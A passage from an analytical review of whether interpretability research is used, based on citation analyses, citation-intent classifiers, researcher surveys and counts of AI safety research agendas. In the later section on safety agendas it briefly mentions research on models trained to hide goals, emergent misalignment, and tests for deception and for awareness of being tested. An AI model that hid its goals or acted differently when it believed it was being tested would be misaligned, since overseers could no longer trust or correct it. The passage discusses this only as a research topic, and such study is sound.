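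The score may not measure influence. In the five-paper example, the analysis paper's score depends as much on the papers it cites as on the papers that cite it. If it had cited nothing, it would have scored 0 despite its two citations. Analysis papers are likely to cite widely, since a researcher who compares several models on several tasks has to credit the source of each model and dataset. IA's high median may therefore show that interpretability researchers draw on many parts of NLP, rather than that their work is widely used there.

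A citation path through a paper also doesn't prove that an idea passed through it. The dialogue researchers might cite the analysis paper for a single remark without looking at the dataset behind it. The graph records only which papers cite which, although Mosbach and colleagues describe central papers as ones that more information passes through.

Removing the bridges is a more direct test of whether they matter. Roytburg (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. The two communities were already largely separate, and removing a small number of bridging authors or papers separated them much further. The same experiment on the NLP graph would delete the IA papers, measure how much longer the paths between other tracks became, and compare this with the effect of deleting the same number of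 papers from another track. If deleting the IA papers hardly changed the paths, IA's high centrality would be weak evidence of its importance to the rest of NLP.

### Comparison with other citation studies

Wahle and colleagues report that NLP, of which interpretability is a small part, cites its own papers more than it used to. The share of citations in NLP papers that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. By 2022, it matched the average for the 23 fields.

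Wahle and colleagues' 40% is a share of all the citations that NLP papers make, whereas IA's 37.1% is a share of the citations that IA papers receive. The first kind of share can be roughly estimated for IA. The ACL and EMNLP papers have about 40 references each, so 477 IA papers would have roughly 19,000. The 846 inside citations are about 4% of those. The true share must be higher, because this estimate leaves out references to interpretability work published elsewhere. Still, it shows how a small field can receive over a third of its citations from its own papers while most of its references go to other work.

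A newer study by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, seems to contradict the finding that NLP is becoming more insular. It examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided AI into five subfields, including NLP, and reports that the subfields rely less on internal citation overall. The two studies draw field boundaries differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Wahle and colleagues focused mainly on NLP's links to distant fields such as linguistics and psychology, and found that computer science's share of NLP's citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. A field could cite neighbouring parts of AI more and linguistics less at the same time, so a finding that it is open or closed depends heavily on which papers count as its neighbours.

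None of these counts can show what would have happened without interpretability research. Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, tried to estimate this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group after an event with the change in an untreated group over the same period. The treated group was papers tagged with a topic, and the event was the topic's breakthrough. They chose 2012 for deep learning, when a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2016 for interpretability, when the explanation method LIME appeared. They concluded that deep learning's impact was 3.1 times that of interpretability.

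The estimate that ranks interpretability second to deep learning, by a factor of three, is weak evidence. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event, and Ochiai and Matsuo report that this assumption failed in several of their tests. Their data end in 2020. The 5.26% average for interpretability also depends heavily on computer vision, which scored 17.44%; the average of the other five fields is 2.8%. Most importantly, the treated papers are the interpretability papers themselves, so the method could record a large impact even if interpretability researchers published more and nobody else took notice.

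Nobody appears to have repeated the IA citation analysis on papers published after 2023. A repeat limited to ACL and EMNLP would cover less of NLP than the original did. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that ACL-family conferences published about 80% of active NLP researchers' papers from 2015 to 2020, but only 63% by 2025. Over the whole period, the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers also publish at those conferences, so a new analysis would need to include papers from them as both citing and cited papers.

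## Reading what each citation is for

Citation counts and centrality scores do not distinguish a passing mention from a borrowed method. Social Science Space (2022) describes a survey of nearly 10,000 authors, which found that most citations did not reflect real influence.

To tell whether a citation reflects actual use of interpretability research, someone has to read the text around it. Mosbach and colleagues had too many citations to read, so they relied on two automatic labels from Semantic Scholar. One gives a citation's purpose, or intent, and the other marks some citations as "highly influential".

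### Background, method or result

*Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) describes the classifier behind the intent labels. The classifier sorts citations into three groups. A background citation gives context about a problem or idea. A method citation shows that the citing paper uses a method, tool, approach or dataset from the cited paper. A result citation compares the two papers' findings.

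Online workers labelled about 9,000 citation sentences from computer science and medicine papers to train the classifier, a neural network that predicts the label from the sentence. The classifier also learned to predict the title of the section a sentence came from and whether a sentence needs a citation, two tasks that required no hand labelling. Section titles help because citations to the methods a paper uses tend to appear in its methods section. On a separate set of sentences that an expert had labelled, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.84 over the three groups.

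It tends to mislabel citations as background, the largest group in the data. It found 81% of the method citations, and about 90% of its method labels were correct, so it undercounts method citations by roughly 10%.

The definition of background is a bigger problem for measuring uptake. An older dataset, ACL-ARC, distinguishes six purposes, including motivation (the cited work gave researchers a reason for their own) and extension. Cohan and colleagues treated both as background, partly because they are rare. Suppose a team designs a new training method because it read that language models ignore part of their input. The sentence crediting that finding can count as background, although on the four-level scale it shows reliance on a finding and perhaps a changed decision. A team that only downloads a dataset, however, makes a method citation. Papers that mainly contribute a finding will therefore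 get background labels even when other researchers depend on them heavily.

### The "highly influential" label

The second label goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert sorted 465 citations between NLP papers into four grades: related work, comparison, use, and extension. The last two counted as important and made up 14.6% of the citations. A second expert checked part of the set and agreed with 93.9% of the judgements about whether a citation was important.

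The classifier uses twelve features of each citation. The most informative is how often the citing paper mentions the cited one in each section, since three mentions under "Methods" suggest that the paper used the cited work, while one under "Related Work" suggests a courtesy citation. Other features include whether the papers share an author, whether the text uses phrases such as "we follow" or "we used", and whether the citation appears in a table or caption. No feature works well alone. When Valenzuela and colleagues tuned each feature to find 90% of the important citations, the best had a precision of 37%. Similarity between the two abstracts had a precision of 14%, about the same as random labelling. The full classifier reached 65%.

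They used that setting in a live search engine because they preferred false alarms to missed citations. If 146 of 1,000 citations were important, it would correctly label about 131 of them and wrongly label about 71 others as important. The shared-author feature also matters for measuring uptake. If an interpretability researcher cites her own earlier analysis in a paper in another track, the citation counts as an outside one and is more likely to be labeled important.

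Semantic Scholar may have changed the model since 2015, though its help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, still refers readers to the original paper. The page also says that the label requires the full text of the citing paper, so some influential citations go unmarked. The published setting would mark about 20% of citations, but the label seems to be rarer than that. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found a share somewhat below 15% in computer science.

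Later checks were less favourable than the original test. Dardas, Sallam and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Research Impact Based on Semantic Scholar Highly Influential Citations*, studied 618 publications on COVID-19 from Jordanian institutions. Semantic Scholar had marked 4.6% of the citations to them as highly influential. The team checked the marked citations of ten papers by hand and agreed with 33 of the 217 labels (15%). The classifier was trained on NLP papers, which differ greatly from medical ones, so this result probably understates its accuracy in NLP.

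Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis*, tested how well both classifiers separate citations that reveal an influence on the citing paper from those that don't. The 2015 method had a precision of 0.72 but a recall of only 0.46. The intent classifier was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from mismatched categories, because their definition of influence includes citing a paper to correct it and they had to convert the three intents into two classes. Still, neither label is a reliable guide to what a single citation is for.

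### Language models as citation readers

Researchers now use language models for the same job. Arnaout and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 50 worked examples and reached 69% accuracy on their test, compared with 62% for the 2015 method. On the standard datasets, however, small language models have done worse than classifiers trained for the task. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models. With prompting alone, the best F1 scores were about 0.65 on the six-way labels and about 0.78 on the three-way labels, where the 2019 classifier scored 0.84.

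In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) found a similar gap with eight newer open models. Their best prompt scored 0.76 on the three-way labels and 0.62 on the six-way ones, while small classifiers they trained on labelled examples scored 0.85 and 0.70. The language models in these two studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest current systems could do.

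When Bezerra and Amancio removed the citation sentence and supplied only abstracts, the score of one of their two best models fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on the three-way labels and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the six-way ones. But supplying more than a few sentences does not necessarily help. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, compared many ways of sorting citations, including giving a model the whole paper. GPT-4.1-mini did best with three sentences of context.

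Some newer schemes come closer to measuring levels of use. *Agents-K1* (2026) grades citations on a five-level scale from peripheral to foundational, and gives each reference the highest grade among its mentions. A critical benchmark and a primary source of support get the same grade, so the scale measures how much a citation matters but not what the citing paper used it for. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) sorts citations in NLP papers into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Its "supporting" class covers evidence, methods and findings, so it would not distinguish borrowing a method from relying on a finding.

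### What other papers cite interpretability for

Mosbach and colleagues compared the intent labels of the leading interpretability and analysis (IA) papers with those of the most cited papers at the same conferences. Other papers cite the leading IA papers mostly as background, less often for methods, and least often to compare results, but cite the leading non-IA papers mostly for methods.

This is weaker evidence against interpretability than it looks, because so many of the leading non-IA papers supply tools. They include HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and BART, a language model, and anyone who uses them makes a method citation by definition. The leading IA papers resemble ordinary papers. Background is the most common purpose in both standard datasets, at 51% and 58% of citations, and Arnaout and colleagues found that only 34% of the citation passages they examined in computer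 science revealed an influence.

In a second comparison, which uses Semantic Scholar's influence label, 22 of the 50 most cited non-IA papers are highly influenced by at least one IA paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 22-to-28 split only weakly supports it. One wrongly flagged reference is enough to move a paper into the group of 22, and one missed citation can leave it in the group of 28. Some of the papers also had little IA work to cite. HotpotQA, for example, appeared in 2018, two years before the IA track existed. Even a correct label shows only that a paper used or extended some IA work, which might have been a dataset.

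### The 456 papers

To see what IA research leads to, Mosbach and colleagues examined the 456 non-IA papers that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited IA papers. More than a third propose a new method. Bias and reasoning are common subjects, while new architectures and pre-training methods appear less often.

The two coders read only titles and abstracts. They assigned themes such as "novel method" or "in-context learning" without a fixed list, merging similar themes as they coded. Each of the 456 papers received about five of the 327 themes. The coders' agreement was 97.5% for these papers and above 90% for every other set they coded. The published percentages fit a count of assigned themes (e.g. 261 of 269 for the 50 leading IA papers), so themes that neither coder assigned do not inflate the agreement. But the coders worked partly together and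 discussed and revised their codes, so the figure does not measure how often two people coding independently would agree.

High agreement also doesn't fix the main limitation, which is that the coders never examined the citations themselves. They recorded what each citing paper was about and relied on Semantic Scholar's label to establish that the IA paper had mattered. A paper can propose a new method and make heavy use of an IA paper even if the IA paper didn't lead to the method. For instance, it might use the IA paper's dataset to test a method that came from somewhere else. An abstract rarely settles this, as the drop in accuracy that Bezerra and Amancio measured suggests. Abstracts also can't show whether the authors would have arrived at the same method without the IA paper.

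The label's errors reduce the count further. At a precision of 65%, about 100 of the 150 method papers would have used or extended one of the ten IA papers. At the 15% that Dardas and colleagues found in medicine, fewer than 25 would have. A third is also an unremarkable share for NLP, where 32% of the 50 most cited non-IA papers propose new methods. Many papers that draw on IA are methods papers, but the figure doesn't show that IA research is especially likely to produce them.

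### Two examples of influence

Mosbach and colleagues name two groups of methods that grew out of IA work. The first concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely hurt performance, and many new in-context learning methods cite their analysis. Methods in the second group aim to reduce bias, and they cite the stereotype datasets of Nangia and colleagues and Nadeem and colleagues.

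The level of use depends on what each citing paper did, and the intent labels are a poor guide to it.

| What the citing paper does | Likely intent label | Level of use |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that researchers have studied how prompt examples work | Background | Mention |
| Chooses prompt examples in a new way because of Min and colleagues' result | Background | Reliance on a finding, and possibly a changed decision |
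| Measures a model's bias with a stereotype dataset before and after a new treatment | Method | Borrowed method |

The in-context learning papers are the stronger example. If a method relies on the finding that correct answers matter little, an error in that finding could undermine the method. But to count the method as a changed decision, we would need evidence that its designers had been planning something else, and the study provides none. Most of the bias papers probably count as borrowing a method. Researchers used the datasets to score their own work, which could succeed or fail whatever Nangia and Nadeem had concluded about the models they tested.

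Both examples count against the claim that analysis never contributes to better models, but neither involves a model's internals, so they don't support a claim about interpretability in the narrow sense.

Orgad and colleagues offer a better candidate. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores information under keys, and this finding about internals helped to motivate later methods for editing what a model knows. However, Mosbach and colleagues count the best-known editing paper, by Meng and colleagues (2022), as IA research itself. A citation from it to Geva and colleagues would therefore be an inside citation and add nothing to the evidence of outside influence. When interpretability researchers turn their own findings into useful tools, a citation graph can show this only as citations within the field.

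### Counterexamples or mainly concepts

Mosbach and colleagues present the new methods among the 456 papers as "concrete counterexamples" to the claim that IA work does not influence improvements to models. Orgad and colleagues, writing two years later, cite the same study as evidence of a shortcoming. They call interpretability's impact "predominantly conceptual" and say most citations do not credit interpretability work with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The two papers share authors, so the disagreement is not between critics and defenders of the field.

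The two readings are partly compatible, because the first is about whether such influence exists and the second is about how common it is. The roughly 150 method papers support the first reading. Even if most of them did not actually draw on IA research, a few dozen that did would refute the claim that it has no influence on new methods. The 22 leading non-IA papers with a highly influential IA citation also support the first reading, but less strongly.

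Several findings support the second reading. Most citations are background citations, the 28 leading papers show no strong IA influence, and few of the 456 papers are about architectures or pre-training. A rough estimate of frequency also supports it. If Semantic Scholar marks at most 15% of citations as highly influential, then the 456 papers come from a pool of at least 3,000 outside papers that cite the top ten, and the method papers make up 5% of that pool or less. The true share could be higher, since the label misses some influential citations, but it would have to be many times higher to be a majority.

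Even so, Orgad and colleagues claim more than the study measured. Nobody coded whether citing papers credit the cited work for a change to training, architecture or evaluation. The background label doesn't settle this, because it also covers findings that motivated a new design. Their claim is especially hard to support for evaluation, since the stereotype datasets are evaluation tools that other researchers evidently use. "Mainly conceptual" is a plausible guess about the typical citation, and it fits the leading IA papers better than "driving new methods" does, but the 2024 data do not establish it.

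A modest amount of reading would show what the citations are for. Papers with known tracks made 1,437 outside citations to IA papers, and Semantic Scholar supplies the text around many citations. Two people could take a random 300 of the 1,437, read three sentences around each, and assign it a level of use. This would estimate the share at each level to within about six percentage points, except for changed decisions, which authors seldom report in the sentence where they cite a paper.

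## Asking researchers what they have used

Authors rarely write that a finding changed their plans, and they don't have to cite a paper that only changed how they think, so learning about these uses requires asking researchers. Mosbach and colleagues did this in an online survey from 19 March to 7 June 2024, alongside their citation analysis.

### Who answered

Four senior NLP researchers piloted the survey. The team then advertised it through their own networks, social media and NLP mailing lists, and encouraged people with no exposure to interpretability to take part. They received 138 responses, of which 41% came from doctoral students, only five from full professors and one from an industry practitioner who does no research.

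The study reports that 61% of respondents do not work on IA, but respondents were not asked this directly. They ticked research areas on a long list, and the 54 people counted as IA researchers appear to be those who ticked "Science of LMs" (language models). That option covers interpretability, but also learning theory and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Someone who analyses bias in language models, which is IA under the survey's definition, could tick only "Societal implications" and be counted as not working on IA.

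The survey is even less precise about AI safety. Fifteen percent of respondents ticked "Safety", which the questionnaire described as security, privacy, misinformation and adversarial attacks. It listed scalable oversight under evaluation, with benchmarks and metrics. The published answers therefore can't show what people working on AI safety agendas think of interpretability.

### What they said they use

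Respondents could tick several ways in which IA influences their own work.

| Influence on the respondent's work | Work on IA | Do not work on IA |
|---|---|---|
| Provides new research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only 9 of the 138 respondents said that IA does not influence their work. Asked how often they use IA concepts day to day, the median IA researcher answered "often" and the median respondent outside IA answered "sometimes".

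Much of this would never appear in a citation graph, but the answers are hard to place on the four-level scale of use. A "new research idea" could be a changed decision, such as dropping one project for another, or just a passing thought prompted by a paper. The concepts in the question about daily use included the "residual stream", the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. An engineer can use that term every day without relying on any finding about it.

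Of 138 respondents, 133 considered IA important. The most common reason, ticked by 90%, was that it helps people understand what models can and cannot do. Half ticked improving models' capabilities. Opinions varied more when Mosbach and colleagues asked about particular kinds of work. 72% called IA very important for research on bias and other social effects, and 63% for reasoning and factuality. The first figure is partly circular, because the survey's definition of IA includes analysing bias.

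Engineering for large language models came last, with 31% of respondents calling IA unimportant and 47% somewhat important, which leaves about 22% for "very important". This answer bears most directly on the criticism that interpretability does not affect how people build models, and it gives that criticism some support. However, the questionnaire's earlier list of research areas described such engineering as distributed training, hardware and unstable optimisation. Respondents who had that description in mind may have had little reason to expect interpretability to help.

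### Slower, but not impossible

Mosbach and colleagues also asked how much respondents agreed that NLP progress in the past five years would have been slower, or would not have been possible, without IA findings. Most agreed that it would have been slower, but not that it would have been impossible. The weaker claim is easy to accept because any useful research speeds a field up a little, and respondents didn't say whether they meant a delay of weeks or years.

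Respondents rated IA's effect on progress lower than others did if they worked on IA, read more of it than of other topics, or often used its concepts. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better and so judge it more accurately. They may also be judging a different set of papers, because an IA researcher reads many average papers while an outsider mostly sees the famous ones.

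A survey team could distinguish between these explanations by asking both groups to rate the same papers, some drawn at random from the IA track and some from its most cited work. If IA researchers still gave lower ratings, differences in reading could not fully explain the gap. If the two groups agreed on each paper and both rated the random ones lower, differences in reading would probably explain it. Some relevant data already exist because respondents could name up to five IA papers that had influenced them. If outsiders named mostly highly cited papers and IA researchers did not, that would favour the second explanation.

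Self-selection could also produce the gap. Interpretability researchers have a reason to answer a survey about their field whatever they think of it, but a translation researcher who finds interpretability useless can ignore the survey, so the outsiders who answered may be unusually enthusiastic. The loose definition of IA researchers may contribute too, because it includes people who study scaling laws, who could doubt that analysis matters much. The definition can't explain the whole gap, though, because heavy readers and frequent users of IA were also more critical.

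### What respondents found missing

Forty-two people answered an optional question about what IA research lacks. A quarter of them said it lacks a big picture or a unified understanding. One wanted researchers to climb "the right hill" towards general understanding rather than study interesting individual behaviours. The next most common complaints were that the work is not useful in practice, does not improve models and does not lead to action. About four people said researchers have not agreed on which methods are reliable, so it is unclear how to judge a result.

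These numbers are small, but the complaints have persisted. In late 2026 Barez and colleagues still counted evaluation methodology among the field's "most pressing open problems". Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. The share might be higher elsewhere, since these researchers had chosen a workshop on practical use, but the workshop's reviewers were also more likely to look for the problem.

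Several respondents rejected the demand for usefulness altogether. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote.

### Useful compared with what?

One respondent objected that the questions measured whether IA is useful, but not whether it is more useful than other research that could use the same time and money. Nearly all competent research has some value, so 133 people can truthfully call IA important even if most of them would cut its budget before that of other research.

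Mosbach and colleagues reply that their citation analysis supplies the relative view, and that the best use of resources "lies in the eye of the beholder". The first claim is weak, because citation counts can't show what authors would have achieved with another approach. As the second suggests, opinions about priorities differ, but a survey can record them. The objection matters most for safety, where *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for comparing interpretability with alternative methods in every application.

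A survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, did ask for comparable ratings. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of 25.

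| Research area | Rank among 76 areas | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 17.5 |
| Studying misalignment through simplified model organisms | 22 | 15.7 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 11.6 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 10.9 |

At most eight people rated any of the three interpretability areas in the table, so the exact ranks mean little. But the gap between applied work and circuits is large, and the raters agreed closely about applied work. They disagreed about circuits, where the importance ratings had a variance of 2.95. On a five-point scale, that means some people gave very high scores and others very low ones. O'Brien and colleagues had told respondents to rate only areas they knew, so the low average for circuits probably reflects doubts among people close to interpretability, much like in the NLP survey. But these ratings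 concern what future research could achieve, not whether anyone has used the results so far.

### How far to trust the answers

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have affected their survey. They cannot estimate a response rate because they don't know how many people saw the advertisements. Simple arithmetic still shows which results self-selection could plausibly have produced.

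A majority of NLP researchers probably does consider IA important. If they were evenly split, those who think it important would have to be about 27 times as likely to respond as those who don't to produce 133 positive answers and 5 negative ones, and selection that strong is hard to believe. The finding that 60% of outsiders get research ideas from IA is much less secure. A true share of one third would still show up as 60% in the survey if those who get ideas from IA were three times as likely to respond.

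Critics seem to be scarce in the sample. Potts, whom the study thanks as a respondent, wrote in 2025 that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Yet only nine of the 138 respondents reported no influence, so few of them probably dismiss the field.

An earlier survey handled sampling better. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) defined their population as everyone with at least two recent papers at ACL venues. That came to 6,323 people, of whom 327, or about 5%, responded. The low response rate is still a problem, but they could check for some of the resulting bias. For example, 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members.

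Wording and politeness can also affect the answers. The question about importance offered eight reasons why IA might be important and one box for people who thought it wasn't, under a survey title that announced the subject. Someone answering a colleague's survey may tick a reason or two out of courtesy. Michael and colleagues instead asked whether most recent research on interpreting black-box models was "on the wrong track", which could push answers the other way. In the same survey, 67% agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, so NLP researchers will criticise their field when given a critical statement to agree with. A survey team could show each version to a random half of the respondents and measure how much the wording changes the result.

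Because respondents rely on memory, they overstate some influences and understate others. People recall a famous paper more easily than the blog post that gave them an idea, and they may forget where they learned something that now seems obvious. The questions about slower progress are even harder to answer, since respondents have to imagine five years of NLP without IA.

### Surveys since 2024

Researchers have less to remember when a survey asks about one recent project. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Position*, surveying 43 researchers and practitioners, 34 of whom had used methods that explain a model after training. Among those who had, 15 said the method had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and one said not at all.

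These answers are encouraging but hard to verify. Fifteen of the 34 also said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and cite earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Most respondents were academics, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability.

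Studies of industry also report growing use, mainly of older tools. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, finds that companies increasingly adapt methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. This counts as uptake of interpretability only if the term is defined broadly.

The available evidence on safety researchers is mostly about their enthusiasm for interpretability rather than their use of it. In *what should ai safety be trying to achieve*, a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, mechanistic interpretability was among the research directions that excited respondents most. The author warns that the respondents were not a representative sample. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked safety researchers, or the developers of leading models, which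 interpretability results they have used and what came of it.

### Questions for a better survey

Such a survey could be short. It would ask each person about their most recently completed project:

- Did you use a finding or tool from interpretability research? Which one?
- Did you cite it?
- Name one decision that would have been different without it. What would you have done instead?
- Did you compare it with a simpler method? Which worked better?

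The answers to the second question would show how much use citation counts miss. If respondents cited only half of the results they used, for instance, citation counts would miss about half of the use. The third question separates changed decisions from general influence, and an answer is useful even if the respondent can't name a decision. The fourth addresses the objection about relative value, at least for respondents who tried an alternative.

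The same people should answer these questions about another field, such as research on efficient training. Politeness and vague memory would probably inflate both sets of answers, so the difference between them would be more informative than either set alone. To limit self-selection, the survey team could invite a random sample of recent authors from each safety agenda and describe the survey as being about research in general. Staff at AI companies may not be free to describe a decision, but many could say whether one had changed.

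## Counting the links between interpretability and safety agendas

Nobody appears to have published a citation graph showing how often one AI safety agenda cites another. The 2026 analysis of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS mentions citation networks only as possible future work. Researchers have counted the papers in each agenda, and a few have studied the links between AI safety as a whole and AI ethics. The paper counts don't include citations, but they show how large interpretability is, which an analyst needs to know before judging whether other agendas cite it a lot or a little.

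### How many papers each agenda has

The 2026 analysis found 2,328 safety papers, 4.2% of all papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019. The language model that identified them also gave each paper one of 17 labels. Interpretability is the largest group, with 657 papers, or 28%. Scalable oversight has 164, dangerous-capability evaluations 55 and model organisms 5. If scalable oversight researchers chose safety papers to cite at random, about 28% of those citations would go to interpretability, so a share of that size would not show a special interest in it.

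The team revised the model's instructions until the results seemed fair, but they report no check against human labels. They give an error estimate only for a separate search for the organisations behind the papers, which missed about 10% of affiliations. Modest labelling errors would hardly change the figure for interpretability, but they could greatly change the figures for small groups. If 1% of the papers under other labels were really about model organisms, that group would have 28 papers instead of five.

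Three quarters of the 2,328 papers date from 2025 or 2026, and the count stops before NeurIPS 2026. Most of the papers have had little time to collect citations, so a citation study of this set would be a better measure of what recent safety papers cite than of how much influence they have had.

### Why five papers are too few

A sample of five papers is too small to show whether research on model organisms uses interpretability. Even if 45% of all model-organism papers cited interpretability work, none of five randomly chosen papers would cite it about one time in twenty.

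These five papers are also probably a biased sample that understates the connection, because the classifier had to choose one label for each paper. A paper in which a team trains a model to hide a goal and then finds the goal with a sparse autoencoder could be labeled as model organisms, interpretability or "Scheming & Deception". The model-organism papers that depend most on interpretability are the most likely to be labeled as interpretability, which would leave them out of the five.

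Much of the work also appears outside conferences. The team warns that conference acceptances miss workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. Other maps also list few papers under the name "model organisms". Delaney and colleagues put just one of their 80 company papers there. A 2025 review by the consultancy Arb Research has no heading for model organisms, but it has one with 17 entries for "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Many of the models in that research fit the definition of a model organism.

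### What other maps add

Arb Research aimed to cover preprints and forum posts as well as published papers. Its reviewers gathered more than 3,000 links, mostly from the year ending in November 2025, and kept about 800. A language model filtered the links and suggested categories, and people then sorted them into roughly 70 agendas. They defined an agenda loosely, as work with similar methods, similar aims or a shared group of people, and allowed a work to appear under more than one.

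| Map | Safety works | Interpretability | Evaluations | Scalable oversight | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three machine learning conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 657 | 55 (dangerous capabilities only) | 164 | 5 |
| Delaney and colleagues, three companies, 2022–2024 | 80 | 19 | 9 | Part of 31 on human feedback | 1 |
| Arb Research, 2024–2025 | About 800 | 202 | 183 | 25 | No heading |

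The last row adds up the entries under Arb's headings for interpretability, for evaluations and for "Make AI solve it", the closest match to scalable oversight. Interpretability makes up about a quarter of safety research in all three maps, which is reassuring given how different their makers' methods were.

The maps disagree much more about evaluations. The conference analysis has 12 interpretability papers for every paper on dangerous capabilities. Arb lists 1.6 interpretability works for every evaluation work, even after excluding 57 entries on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), which the conference analysis counts separately. The gap is partly because Arb's category is broader and includes tests for deception and for awareness of being tested. The rest is probably because much evaluation work appears outside conferences. Adjusting for the size of each agenda will therefore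 give different results for evaluations depending on which map the analyst uses.

The company review missed some interpretability papers because of how the reviewers searched. In the comments under Zach Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, who had noticed that much of his team's interpretability work was missing, listed three papers and two forum posts, plus two more papers that would count under a broad definition. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website, the two places where the reviewers had looked. The reviewers had also included Anthropic's short updates on circuits, because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but not DeepMind posts that Conmy considered comparable. Adding the five missing papers would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28%, if the search had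 missed nothing in other categories.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined a broader set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, and classed 1,178 of them (12%) as being about safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. The safety researchers who might use interpretability are therefore increasingly people who work on models before release, often inside companies that don't publish their decisions, but the counts don't show whether they use it.

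*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The figures cover about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, including many on algorithmic fairness, data poisoning and explainable machine learning. They don't separate citations by source, so safety researchers citing each other could account for the whole difference.

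The averages also depend heavily on a small group of articles. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author average 48 citations. The most cited 14% average 235 and receive about two thirds of the citations, while the rest average about 18.

### Shared authors or citations

Roytburg and Beck Miller used coauthorship rather than citations to measure links between AI safety and AI ethics. They argue that writing a paper together is the most direct evidence of engagement with someone's research. They consider citations noisy and only a loose indication of what the citing researchers took from a work. Citations also have a direction, which complicates a study of how separate two communities are.

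Roytburg and Miller's network ties two authors together if they have written a paper together, and 83.1% of these ties connect people from the same camp. The camps are of similar size, so random pairing would give about 50%, and chance does not explain the separation.

However, the 83.1% figure seems to count only ties among specialists in safety or ethics, which leaves out half of the authors. The network has 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 2,328 of them (51%) specialized in neither field because their work mixed the two. The published percentages fit a calculation that ignores every tie involving these people. If the specialists had 100 ties among themselves, with 47 inside safety, 36 inside ethics and 17 between the two, 83% would stay within a camp. Safety specialists would have 64 ties, including 47 (73%) with each other, and ethics specialists would have 53, including 36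 (68%) with each other. Roytburg and Miller report the same percentages for the two camps.

The study also cannot separate interpretability from other safety agendas. Its list of safety keywords includes "mechanistic interpretability", "scalable oversight" and "model organism", so a paper coauthored by an interpretability researcher and an oversight researcher counts as a tie within the safety camp.

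Even with separate labels for each agenda, shared authorship would capture only some kinds of uptake. It can reveal help that never appears in a reference list, as when an interpretability researcher runs probes for an evaluation team and becomes a co-author. But it misses everyone who uses a finding without knowing the people who made it. A co-authorship tie also doesn't show which side contributed what. Large teams have a disproportionate effect, since a paper with 20 authors can create 190 ties and a paper with two creates only one. Citations also capture use by strangers and show who drew on whom, although many are passing mentions.

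Other researchers have already confused co-authorship with citation. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes Roytburg and Miller's work as a study of "citation patterns" that found "citation homophily", meaning that each community mostly cites itself. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, not citations. Two communities that rarely write papers together could still read each other's work closely.

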